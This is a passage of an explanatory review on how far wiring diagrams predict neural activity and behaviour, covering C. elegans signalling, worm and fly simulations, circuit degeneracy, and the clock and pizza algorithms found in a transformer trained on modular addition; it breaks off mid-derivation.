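A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after the researchers converted its voltages into calcium responses using the most favourable scaling factor. Guessing the same average response for every pair, without using the connectome, would have been more accurate.

Wrong connection strengths and signs could explain the failure, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measured responses, allowing only connections found in the connectome. Agreement improved but remained poor.

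They also tried to predict the spontaneous activity recorded in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted poorly which neurons would be active together, and the simulation did somewhat better. The measured signals gave the best predictions, particularly when the researchers drove a chosen set of six neurons and calculated how the activity spread. This comparison favours the atlas because its measurements already include the strengths, signs and timings that a modeller working from anatomy has to guess.

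### Signals that bypass the synapses

To test whether wireless signals contributed to the mismatch, the researchers repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. Neurons package neuropeptides, and some other transmitters such as dopamine, in small sacs called dense-core vesicles. The protein UNC-31 helps these vesicles fuse with the cell membrane and release their contents. Without UNC-31, this release fails, but ordinary synapses and gap junctions should keep working.

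The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections than normal worms, and their signals matched the wiring better, though still not well. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that the neurons URX, ADL and AWB would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The three neurons have receptors for peptides that RID produces, and the shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

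Randi and colleagues then searched the whole atlas and found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants. In one pair, stimulating M3L, a neuron in the pharynx (the worm's feeding organ), activates the neuron URYVL, although no synapse or gap junction joins them. The signals in these pairs were about as fast as other signals. Neuropeptides can therefore activate a neuron within seconds, or even in less than a second, as well as slowly adjust how excitable it is.

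Fifty-three pairs are only 4% of the functional connections. The true number is probably higher, because a pair that communicates through both synapses and peptides would not pass the test. But a signal that travels partly through the wiring and partly by peptide could also disappear in the mutants. The count also assumes that the mutation has no other effect on the nervous system.

### A model that keeps the wiring and fits the rest

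The atlas could suggest that the connectome is of little use for predicting signals. A second study from the same laboratory points the other way. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, built a model in which one neuron can influence another directly only if the connectome shows a synapse between them. They fitted the model to recordings of worms under stimulation. In simplified form it is

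x(t + 1) = W x(t) + u(t) + noise

Here x lists the activity of all the neurons, u is the stimulation, and W contains the strength and sign of each connection, with zeros for unconnected pairs.

The researchers tested the model on recordings from worms they had not used to fit it. Its predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. The model also predicted the activity of neurons hidden from it from the activity of the others. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the connectome, putting the same number of connections in the wrong places. Adding connections that are not in the connectome did not improve its performance.

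The model also accounts for responses between neurons that have no direct connection. If a steady input u holds the network at a constant level of activity, and we ignore the noise, the equation gives

x = u + Wu + W²u + W³u + …

The sum converges if activity dies away when the input stops. The term Wu is the effect of direct connections, W²u is the effect of all two-step routes, and so on. A matrix with few non-zero entries can therefore produce responses throughout the network.

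### How both results can hold

| Model | Source of strengths and signs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation from anatomy | Synapse counts and gene expression | Size of response across all pairs | R² below zero |
| The same, refitted | Measured responses | Size of response across all pairs | Better, but still poor |
| Creamer and colleagues | Recordings during stimulation | Responses in worms not used for fitting | 92% of the data's own reproducibility |

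The connectome shows where a signal can go, and the stimulation data show how strong each connection is and in which direction it acts, so the first and third results are compatible. Modellers who have only the connectome must guess the strengths and directions, and the usual guesses are bad.

The second result is harder to reconcile with the third, since both models had a fixed wiring diagram with fitted strengths and signs. One difference is that Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths as if the network were linear and had reached a steady level, then tested them in a simulation without those simplifications. The fitted values were therefore not the best ones for the model under test. Creamer and colleagues used the same kind of model for fitting and testing, and fitted it to activity as it changed over time.

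The scores also measure different things. R² counts all the variation between pairs, including variation that would not recur in a repeat experiment, whereas the 92% is relative to what does recur. If the responses in two groups of worms correlated at 0.5, a model could reach 92% with a correlation of only 0.46. A score of 92% therefore means that the model captures most of what is predictable from one worm to another, which may be much less than what happens in any one worm.

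It remains unclear why the model does well without including wireless signals. One explanation is that they make up only a small part of the total signaling. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", while Creamer cautioned that the wireless signal may matter a great deal for an individual connection. Both thought more data might change this assessment. Because responses vary so much between animals, a small wireless contribution would be easy to miss.

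The model may also attribute wireless signals to wired connections. Any neuron in the connectome can reach any other in at most four steps, so the fitting procedure has many routes to choose from. Suppose neuron A activates C with a peptide, at a strength of 0.3, and synapses also run from A to B and from B to C, but the second synapse is silent. A model that gave these synapses strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 would predict the right response in C, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Stimulating B would expose the error, because the model predicts a response of 0.6 in C and the worm shows none. The researchers stimulated most of the neurons in the head, which limits how many false routes a fitted model can contain. But a third of the pairs have no measurement, and most of the other measurements are uncertain.

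The *unc-31* mutants would provide a direct test. A model fitted to normal worms contains no peptide signals to switch off, so it cannot predict that RID's influence on URX, ADL and AWB will fade in these mutants. The model has succeeded in predicting the effect of stimulating single neurons in new animals, but that success does not extend to an intervention on a mechanism it lacks. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who was not involved in the work, suggested checking the model's inferred causes in a part of the connectome that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

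### Different hubs in the wiring and the signals

Even if the wiring does not predict the size of individual signals, the wiring and the signals might share a broad organisation. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested this in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024; published in PRX Life in 2025). They treated the connectome and the signal atlas as two networks of the same neurons and looked for communities, which are groups of neurons with similar patterns of connection.

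The two sets of communities agreed only slightly better than chance. The exception was the pharynx, whose neurons form a nearly separate nervous system. They appeared as a community in both networks, but their signals were less isolated than expected from the wiring, perhaps because neurons such as M3L also send peptides to the rest of the head.

The two networks also have different hubs. Each has a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that are also densely connected to one another. Only two of the 16 neurons in the signalling network's rich club are also in the connectome's: AVEL and AVER, which help drive backward crawling. Across all neurons, a neuron's number of anatomical connections correlated only weakly with its number of functional ones (r = 0.22). The connectome's hubs are mostly interneurons, which link other neurons, but the signalling hubs include about as many sensory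 and motor neurons. Anatomical connections also tend to run from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons, while the signals showed no clear tendency to do so.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. Neurons observed more often had more functional connections (r = 0.71), though Dvali and colleagues found that this could not account for the rich club. They also treated connections as either present or absent, so weak and strong ones counted equally.

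Signals could all travel through the wiring even though the wiring diagram and the signal map have different hubs. In the equation above, the response to a stimulus is a sum over all routes, so excitation along one route can cancel inhibition along another. A neuron with many synapses may therefore have few measurable effects. The comparison shows that one cannot assume the most connected neurons in a connectome have the most influence.

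*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) reports that earlier recordings linked hubs in the worm's wiring to correlated activity across the whole brain, and that inhibiting several hubs at once disrupted those correlations. It still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

### Predicting behaviour from the wiring

A worm backs away from a gentle touch near the head and crawls forward after a touch near the tail. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues traced this reflex through six touch receptor neurons, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. They identified candidate routes from the wiring and tested them by killing cells with a laser and touching the worms again. They found two pathways for a touch near the head, through the interneurons AVD and AVB, and one for a touch near the tail, through PVC. The wiring reduced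 the number of cells they had to test, but they still needed the laser experiments to find out which routes the reflex used.

In 2017 Gang Yan, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues used the connectome to predict which neurons the worm needs for movement. They drew on control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs, and wrote the network as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where A holds the connections and B shows which neurons receive the input. From A and B one can calculate how many muscles the input can steer independently. For almost any choice of connection strengths, this number depends only on which connections exist. The researchers deleted each neuron in turn and recalculated. If the number dropped, they predicted that losing the neuron would affect movement.

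They identified 12 classes of neurons. Earlier laser experiments had already implicated 11 of them in movement, but nobody knew the function of the twelfth, a single neuron called PDB. When the researchers killed PDB, the worms' large body bends lost much of their normal bias towards one side, belly or back. The method also made different predictions for neurons of the same class. Among the DD motor neurons, it predicted that killing DD04, DD05 or DD06 alone would affect movement, but killing any one of the others would not. The researchers tested DD02 to DD05, and the predictions were correct for all four.

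These predictions were made before the experiment, from the wiring alone. They succeed because they concern only whether a route exists, and the missing connection strengths and signs hardly affect that. This also limits them, because the calculation implies that losing PDB will affect movement, but not that the worm will bend differently, or by how much.

### Simulated worms

Predicting the worm's movement requires connecting a model of its neurons to a model of its body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match the animal's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. According to the report, worm models now reproduce specific behaviours, but the field has no standard tests and most brain models still omit neuromodulation,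 the chemical adjustment of how neurons respond.

OpenWorm, an open-source project, is the best-known attempt to simulate a whole worm. Its design document *DD002* (2026) describes a model of all 302 neurons that calculates the flow of ions through each cell's membrane. The neurons drive simulated muscles in a simulated body. By the project's standard, the model succeeds if measurements of its crawling are within 15% of those from real worms.

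The project has since set itself harder tests. OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026) states that a model that moves correctly but has the wrong electrical behaviour has failed as a mechanism. It sets these targets:

- The pattern of activity across pairs of neurons should correlate with the Princeton data at above 0.5.
- The simulated effect of removing neuropeptides should correlate at above 0.3 with the difference between normal and *unc-31* worms.
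- For at least 70% of published interventions, such as killing or silencing a neuron, the model should change in the right direction.

These targets are modest, though they cover interventions and internal activity as well as movement. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and where an intervention can only raise or lower something, guessing would be right half the time. When OpenWorm published the document in February 2026, it still listed the scripts for all these tests as "to be created". Only about seven of the worm's 128 neuron classes have electrical or calcium recordings detailed enough for a direct check of single cells.

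BAAIWorm, which a group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, connects a detailed model of 136 neurons to a soft body in a simulated fluid. The body's movement changes what the worm senses, which changes the neurons' activity. The simulated worm moves towards an attractive source along a zigzag path. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that combine brains and bodies, describes these movements as consistent with experiments.

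More recent work has concentrated on the link from neurons to movement. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) combines wiring, neural activity and body mechanics to identify the pathways from sensation to behaviour. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) covers a smaller set of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Stimulating each simulated neuron in turn produced a map in the same form as the Princeton atlas, so the two can be compared neuron by neuron. Without stimulation, the neurons for forward crawling settled at a higher level than those for reversing, which fits the worm's tendency to move forward.

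A map of this kind is a better test of mechanism than lifelike crawling, which models with very different internal workings can produce. Researchers have even made a simulated fly walk using the worm's connectome instead of the fly's. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) consider it essentially impossible to work out the interactions between neurons from behaviour, or even from recordings of spontaneous activity, because many combinations of neuronal properties give the same result. They consider OpenWorm a major step, but one that lacked the data it needed because nobody had done the experiments.

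### Complete recording, perturbation and simulation

Haspel and colleagues propose a standard for a full mechanistic account of the worm. They compare the task to simulating a microprocessor, which requires a list of the components and a rule for how each one responds to its inputs. The rule for a neuron would give its activity as a function of its inputs and the worm's internal state, and would cover peptide signals as well as synapses.

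The standard has three parts. Researchers must record every neuron, since each needs a rule. They must perturb every neuron, alone and in combination, since two neurons can be active together without one influencing the other. And they must combine all the rules in one simulation and connect it to a body and an environment. The simulation succeeds if a thousand simulated worms react to any stimulation as a thousand real ones would, and if it reproduces crawling, feeding, defecation, egg-laying and mating, including how much they vary between animals, under a range of conditions and interventions.

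The Princeton atlas meets part of this standard. It covers most of the head but not the rest of the body, and it records what happens after stimulating one neuron at a time. Haspel and colleagues point out that such data give only average, linear effects. If a neuron responds only when two of its inputs are active together, stimulating them separately will not reveal this response.

To test combinations, they suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light. A flash would then activate a random set of neurons in each worm, two on average, and a single automated microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year. If the chances are independent, each of the 45,451 possible pairs would be activated together about twice a year, and each of the 4.5 million possible triples about once in 70 years. More microscopes would help, but complete perturbation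 has to mean testing enough combinations to infer the rules, rather than all of them, and this is only possible if the rules are fairly simple.

More experiments are needed because of the dependence on internal state. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded neurons across the brain in moving worms and found that some change which behaviour they represent when the animal's state changes. A rule measured in a worm held still may therefore not apply to one searching for food.

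Haspel and colleagues leave learning out of their minimum standard because it takes longer than the recordings they have in mind. However, *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that the worm can learn within a single trial of about a minute, so learning may change some of the rules while researchers are measuring them.

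## A worm connectome that makes a simulated fly walk

In 2026 a group at the University of Washington attached a model of the worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fruit fly, and the fly walked. They named the result the digital sphinx and presented it as a warning about how easily a simulated animal can be mistaken for a model of a real one.

The warning was aimed at the neurotechnology company Eon Systems, which announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, wrote that the fly's connectome and a simple neuron model were enough to control a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company also used deep reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to connect the brain to the body, and had not published the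 details. Bingni Brunton's group in Washington released the sphinx two weeks after the announcement.

### How the sphinx works

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) started with the worm's 302 neurons. They guessed the strengths and signs of the connections from synapse counts and transmitters, and did not train or correct them. This kind of guess had predicted the worm's own signals badly.

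The fly body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of the legs and body and how fast these are changing. The researchers fed the readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons by random projection, so each neuron received an arbitrary mixture of them. A neuron that detects chemicals in a real worm might receive a blend of leg angles. At the other end, an artificial network called the decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. In outline:

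r(t + 1) = F(W r(t) + P s(t))

torques(t) = D(r(t))

Here r is the activity of the worm's neurons, s is the sensor readings, W is the connectome, P is the random projection and F is the neurons' response. The decoder D reads only the motor neurons. It was the only part trained, with a reward for moving the leg joints as real walking flies do. The resulting joint angles and leg coordination were highly realistic.

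The loop through the body explains much of this. As the legs step, the sensor readings rise and fall, driving the worm's neurons through a cycle too. The motor neurons' activity therefore encodes the legs' positions in scrambled form, and a flexible enough decoder can learn to recover them. Engineers use the same arrangement in reservoir computing, where they feed a signal into a fixed recurrent network (one whose units feed back on one another), often with random connections, and train only the readout. Brunton and colleagues call the model "biologically meaningless" and think a random network would do as well as the worm's connectome, since all the learning happens in the decoder.

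Srinivas Turaga, who builds connectome models of the fly, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that without knowing Eon's methods, it was unclear whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded the point and suggested "embodied model" as a better name.

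### The control nobody ran

Brunton and colleagues did not try a random network. In the reviews published by eLife, one of the three referees of *The digital sphinx* asked for this control, along with a shuffled connectome and a simpler dynamical system in place of the worm's. The same referee noted that copying a stretch of walking may be an easy computation, in which case success would mean little regardless of the wiring.

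The other two reviews questioned whether the model is meaningless. Worms crawl by undulating, so their connectome may contain circuits that produce a rhythm, and the decoder may have converted that rhythm into steps. Fly walking is also thought to depend on simple rhythm generators with further circuits downstream. Brunton and colleagues attribute the cycling in the worm's neurons to the leg sensors, which would weaken the objection. One could test this by cutting the sensory input and seeing whether the neurons keep cycling.

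One reviewer also asked a harder question. If the group had used a fly brain and connected the sensors sensibly, could they have told from the trained model whether it was meaningful?

Researchers can test part of this by comparing the real wiring with rewired versions. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of two male flies, with about 10,000 neurons in each simulation. They used synapse counts as fixed weights and trained nothing. They applied a constant drive to two neurons that start forward walking in real flies and read the output directly from the motor neurons. For each fly, they also built 30 rewired networks, some of which preserved much of the real structure, such as the number of connections each neuron has. They used the same search to tune three overall settings for every network, real or rewired.

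In one fly, 9 of the 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real one, and in the other, 14 were. But no rewired network matched the real one in coordination. The researchers scored how strongly opposing muscle groups alternate, using the negative of the correlation between the motor neurons that extend a joint and those that flex it. In the first fly, the real wiring scored 0.31 and no rewired network reached 0.15. In the second, the real wiring scored 0.17 and none scored above 0.08.

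Guan and colleagues traced the difference to an arrangement Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago, in which neurons that excite one muscle inhibit the opposing muscle. When they swapped inputs between the extending and flexing groups, the alternation vanished, though the motor neurons stayed active. Swaps within a group preserved 81–96% of the score. A stricter version, which left the strength of each motor neuron's input nearly unchanged, gave the same result in the first fly. Coordination also collapsed in the second fly, but the experiment did not meet some of the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

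So alternation in an untrained model is fairly good evidence that its wiring matters, but a walking rhythm is poor evidence. Training makes the wiring's contribution harder to judge. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the fly's brain connectome a trained encoder, a trained decoder and trainable properties for each neuron. On the sharpest turns they tested, the model's angle error was 8.3 degrees. The real wiring helped, but a network with the same number of connections per neuron and shuffled partners could also walk, with an error of 13.6 degrees. A fully random network had an error of 125 degrees.

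Jin and colleagues treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, while Guan and colleagues treated it as inhibitory. Both found that the real wiring outperformed shuffled wiring, so this advantage doesn't show that a model's connections have the right signs.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Trained decoders are not the only reason that different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. In lobsters and crabs, a small group of neurons drives part of the stomach in a three-part rhythm called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, and used five or six versions of each neuron. Then they simulated every combination:

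5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. They accepted a circuit only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The accepted circuits included every possible combination of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. You therefore couldn't tell from the rhythm alone whether any one of those six synapses existed. But the seventh, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was weak in 99.9% of the accepted circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. A conclusion is safe if it holds across nearly all the mechanisms that fit the data, even when nobody knows which one is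 true.

Conversely, circuits with identical synaptic strengths produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed. A later study of the same circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, tested 100 parameter sets with similar output and found that the rhythm withstood changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own electrical properties. This is a problem for predictions from a connectome, which leaves out those properties.

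These models are simplified. Prinz and colleagues note that real circuits must also work under many chemical modulators, and this requirement might rule out some of the combinations. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes the remaining differences as "cryptic" because they don't show in ordinary output. Injecting current into one neuron of an oscillating network can reveal them, since the resulting shift in timing depends on the connections.

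### Twins that diverge when disturbed

A model can closely match the activity of every neuron in a network and still respond differently to stimulation, even though matching every neuron seems a much stricter test than matching a rhythm. *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) showed this with artificial networks, where the right answer is known. The reference was a recurrent network of 200 units, trained to make a decision after a delay. Other networks, the "twins", were trained to reproduce its behaviour and the activity of each of its units, and did so almost perfectly. But their connections were quite different from the reference network's, and when all the networks received the same pattern of stimulation, their activity diverged drastically.

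The linear equation from the worm model, x(t + 1) = W x(t) + u(t), shows how this can happen. Suppose that during the task the activity x stays within a few dimensions, say five of 200. The recordings then show only what W does to those five directions. Adding any matrix Δ that gives zero on them to W leaves the activity during the task unchanged. W has 40,000 entries, and the choice of Δ has 200 × 195 = 39,000 degrees of freedom. If a stimulus p pushes the activity out of the five directions, the two networks differ by Δp at the next step.

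The recordings do determine part of the network's connectivity. Zhang found that the reference network and all its twins shared a simple core of connectivity that drives the task. This core is "low-rank", meaning that it acts through only a few patterns of activity. Stimulation aligned with it had nearly the same effect in all the networks, so an experimenter who wants a dependable effect should choose that kind of stimulation.

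The rest of the wiring may still matter. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that, in networks trained for navigation-like tasks, a low-rank core produced the main pattern of activity, but accurate localisation and robustness to unfamiliar inputs needed further connectivity. An account that covers only the core could fail on new kinds of input.

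### When the wiring is known

A connectome removes most of the freedom that Zhang's twins had in their connections. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the freedom that remains. They gave a "student" network the connections of a "teacher" but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They then fitted the student to recordings from some of the teacher's neurons and compared the two networks' activity in the other neurons.

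The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance from a small number of recordings. The number needed depended on the number of dimensions in the activity, not on the size of the network. The method failed without the connectome. The theory also identifies which neurons are most worth recording. The researchers applied it to two fly circuits, one for movement in the larva and one for sense of direction in the adult.

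This is encouraging for large brains, whose activity often has far fewer dimensions than they have neurons. But the student starts with the teacher's connections and has to learn only the properties of single neurons. The worm's connectome doesn't reliably give the signs and strengths of its connections either, so this result doesn't directly apply to it.

### A model of the fly's eye that predicted its activity

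The best counterexample to the sphinx also combines a connectome with a trained decoder. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 free parameters. The circuit repeats across the eye in 721 nearly identical columns, so neurons of one type could share the same resting voltage and time constant, and all connections between two types could share one strength per synapse. The researchers took the synapse counts from the connectome and the sign of each connection from data on transmitters and receptors.

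They trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, using no recordings of neural activity, and then compared it with measurements from 26 earlier studies. One test was whether a neuron responds more strongly to light turning on or off. The median prediction of the ten models that did best at the task was right for all 32 cell types for which experiments had established the answer. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect the direction of motion and that the cells feeding them do not. They made some errors, such as predicting the wrong sign for the response of Tm4 cells to brief flashes.

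The decoder is one reason this worked, while the sphinx's makers learned nothing about worms. It receives the activity at a single instant, and detecting motion requires comparing past and present, so the modelled circuit had to make that comparison itself. The full model also did better at the task than the decoder alone, and the sphinx had no such control. Light entered through the photoreceptors, as it does in the fly, so the activity of each model neuron could represent what it represents in the animal.

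Lappalainen and colleagues also removed the constraints one at a time. With the full connectome but random values for the free parameters, the model still predicted the preference for light or dark, but it needed training to predict the preferred direction of motion. When they trained the model but supplied only which cell types connect to which, its predictions were poor. The model needed accurate signs to predict the light or dark preference, and synapse counts to predict the direction each T4 or T5 subtype prefers.

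Sparse wiring also makes it easier to recover a network's activity from its connection diagram and its task. In a simulation with networks that classify handwritten digits, the recovered activity correlated with the true activity at 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed. When 80% existed, the correlation fell to 0.38, but it was above 0.9 if the researchers also had estimates of the connection strengths.

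Even so, the 50 models the researchers trained with the same wiring and task disagreed about T4c, a cell that responds to upward motion in real flies. In one cluster of models T4c preferred upward motion, in another it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The clusters' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so having the direction backwards raised the error by less than half a percent on average. In the backwards models, Mi4 and Mi9, two cells that inhibit T4c, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Measuring T4c alone is enough to identify the right cluster, which also gives the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. We would expect this from Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, in which a few recordings can resolve what the connectome leaves open.

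### Predictions that an imitation gets wrong

An imitation will usually match what it was trained to match, so the useful predictions are about things it wasn't trained on. Comparing the sphinx's activity with recordings of worm neurons would have been enough to test it. Internal activity would not be enough to test Zhang's twins, because they were trained on it. The fly vision model's predictions of internal activity count in its favor because it was not trained on that activity.

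A good fit is even less informative when only some of the neurons are recorded. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues built two circuits that keep a running total of a signal. One holds the total in a self-sustaining pattern of activity, and the other passes it along a chain. They fitted a standard model to 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, but both indicated a self-sustaining pattern, which was wrong for the chain. The fitted model had only five internal dimensions, too few for a long chain, so it could retain the total for long only through self-sustaining activity.

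Interventions are better at exposing such errors, as Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They fitted several kinds of network to undisturbed activity from two simulated brain areas, A and B, then stimulated or silenced B and compared each network's response in A with the true response. The table gives the mismatch for a circuit in which B feeds back to A (lower is better).

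| Fitted network | Undisturbed | B disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic recurrent network | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Network with biological constraints | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| The same, but neurons can both excite and inhibit | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| The same, but inhibition can cross between areas | 0.18 | 1.19 |

The generic network fitted undisturbed activity slightly better than the constrained one, but it was far worse under disturbance. Its predictions of how often area A would become active were then off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained network. Recordings from mice showed the same reversal. A researcher who chose between these models by their fit to undisturbed activity would therefore have chosen the one that was worse at predicting the effects of disturbance.

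Some interventions distinguish between models better than others. If we stimulated the core that Zhang's networks share, all the twins would look correct. To find out which of several well-fitting models has the right mechanism, we have to compute where their predictions disagree and disturb the system there.

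## Modular addition: a transformer whose algorithm was worked out

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, called the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is twelve, ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. The best-known attempt at a full account of a trained transformer concerns a small network that learned this task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the first version in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Later work has filled its largest gap and disputed one of its steps.

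Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

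### Adding numbers as angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The embedding table holds the cosine and sine of this angle, which give a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points as in the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

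sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network computes the score at several frequencies and adds the results.

Take 5 + 4 with modulus 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. That point is at 102.9 degrees, two steps around the circle. The candidates score as follows:

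| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The waves all peak together only at the right answer. With modulus 7, its score leads the runner-up's by 0.38 with one frequency and 1.60 with two. With modulus 113, frequency 1 alone would give a lead of 0.0015, so a network needs several frequencies to give the right answer a clear lead. The network Nanda and colleagues studied uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

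### The evidence for the algorithm

The researchers first looked for periodic structure with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding table, and the later layers use five of these. The matrix that converts neuron activity into answer scores consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its size. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores across all input pairs and candidate answers. The fit is looser for single neurons, where a formula with one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512.

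Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, whereas deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. The loss was already tiny, so this improvement hardly matters in practice, but it suggests that what the algorithm leaves out is mostly noise. When they blocked the ten directions in neuron activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

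Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues track what happens during the long delay before the jump. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the training loss with those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorises the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually comes to rely on them, although its test loss barely changes. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase, when weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights throughout training) removes the memorised solution. Most of the mechanism therefore forms before test accuracy jumps. But these measures require knowing the final frequencies, and the researchers could not predict when a network would make the jump.

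### Clock and pizza

The identities require multiplying a function of a by a function of b. An attention layer can do this because its attention weights depend on the input. To see what happens without that ability, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one standard and one whose attention always gives the two numbers equal weight. They concluded that the standard network uses the procedure above, which they named the "clock", and that the other uses a different one, the "pizza".

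The pizza procedure averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or directly opposite. The MLP then doubles the angle. In the example with modulus 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is at 231.4 degrees. Doubling gives 462.9, which is one full turn past 102.9, the angle of 2. The name comes from the midpoints, which fill the inside of the circle, where each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

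The score now has an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

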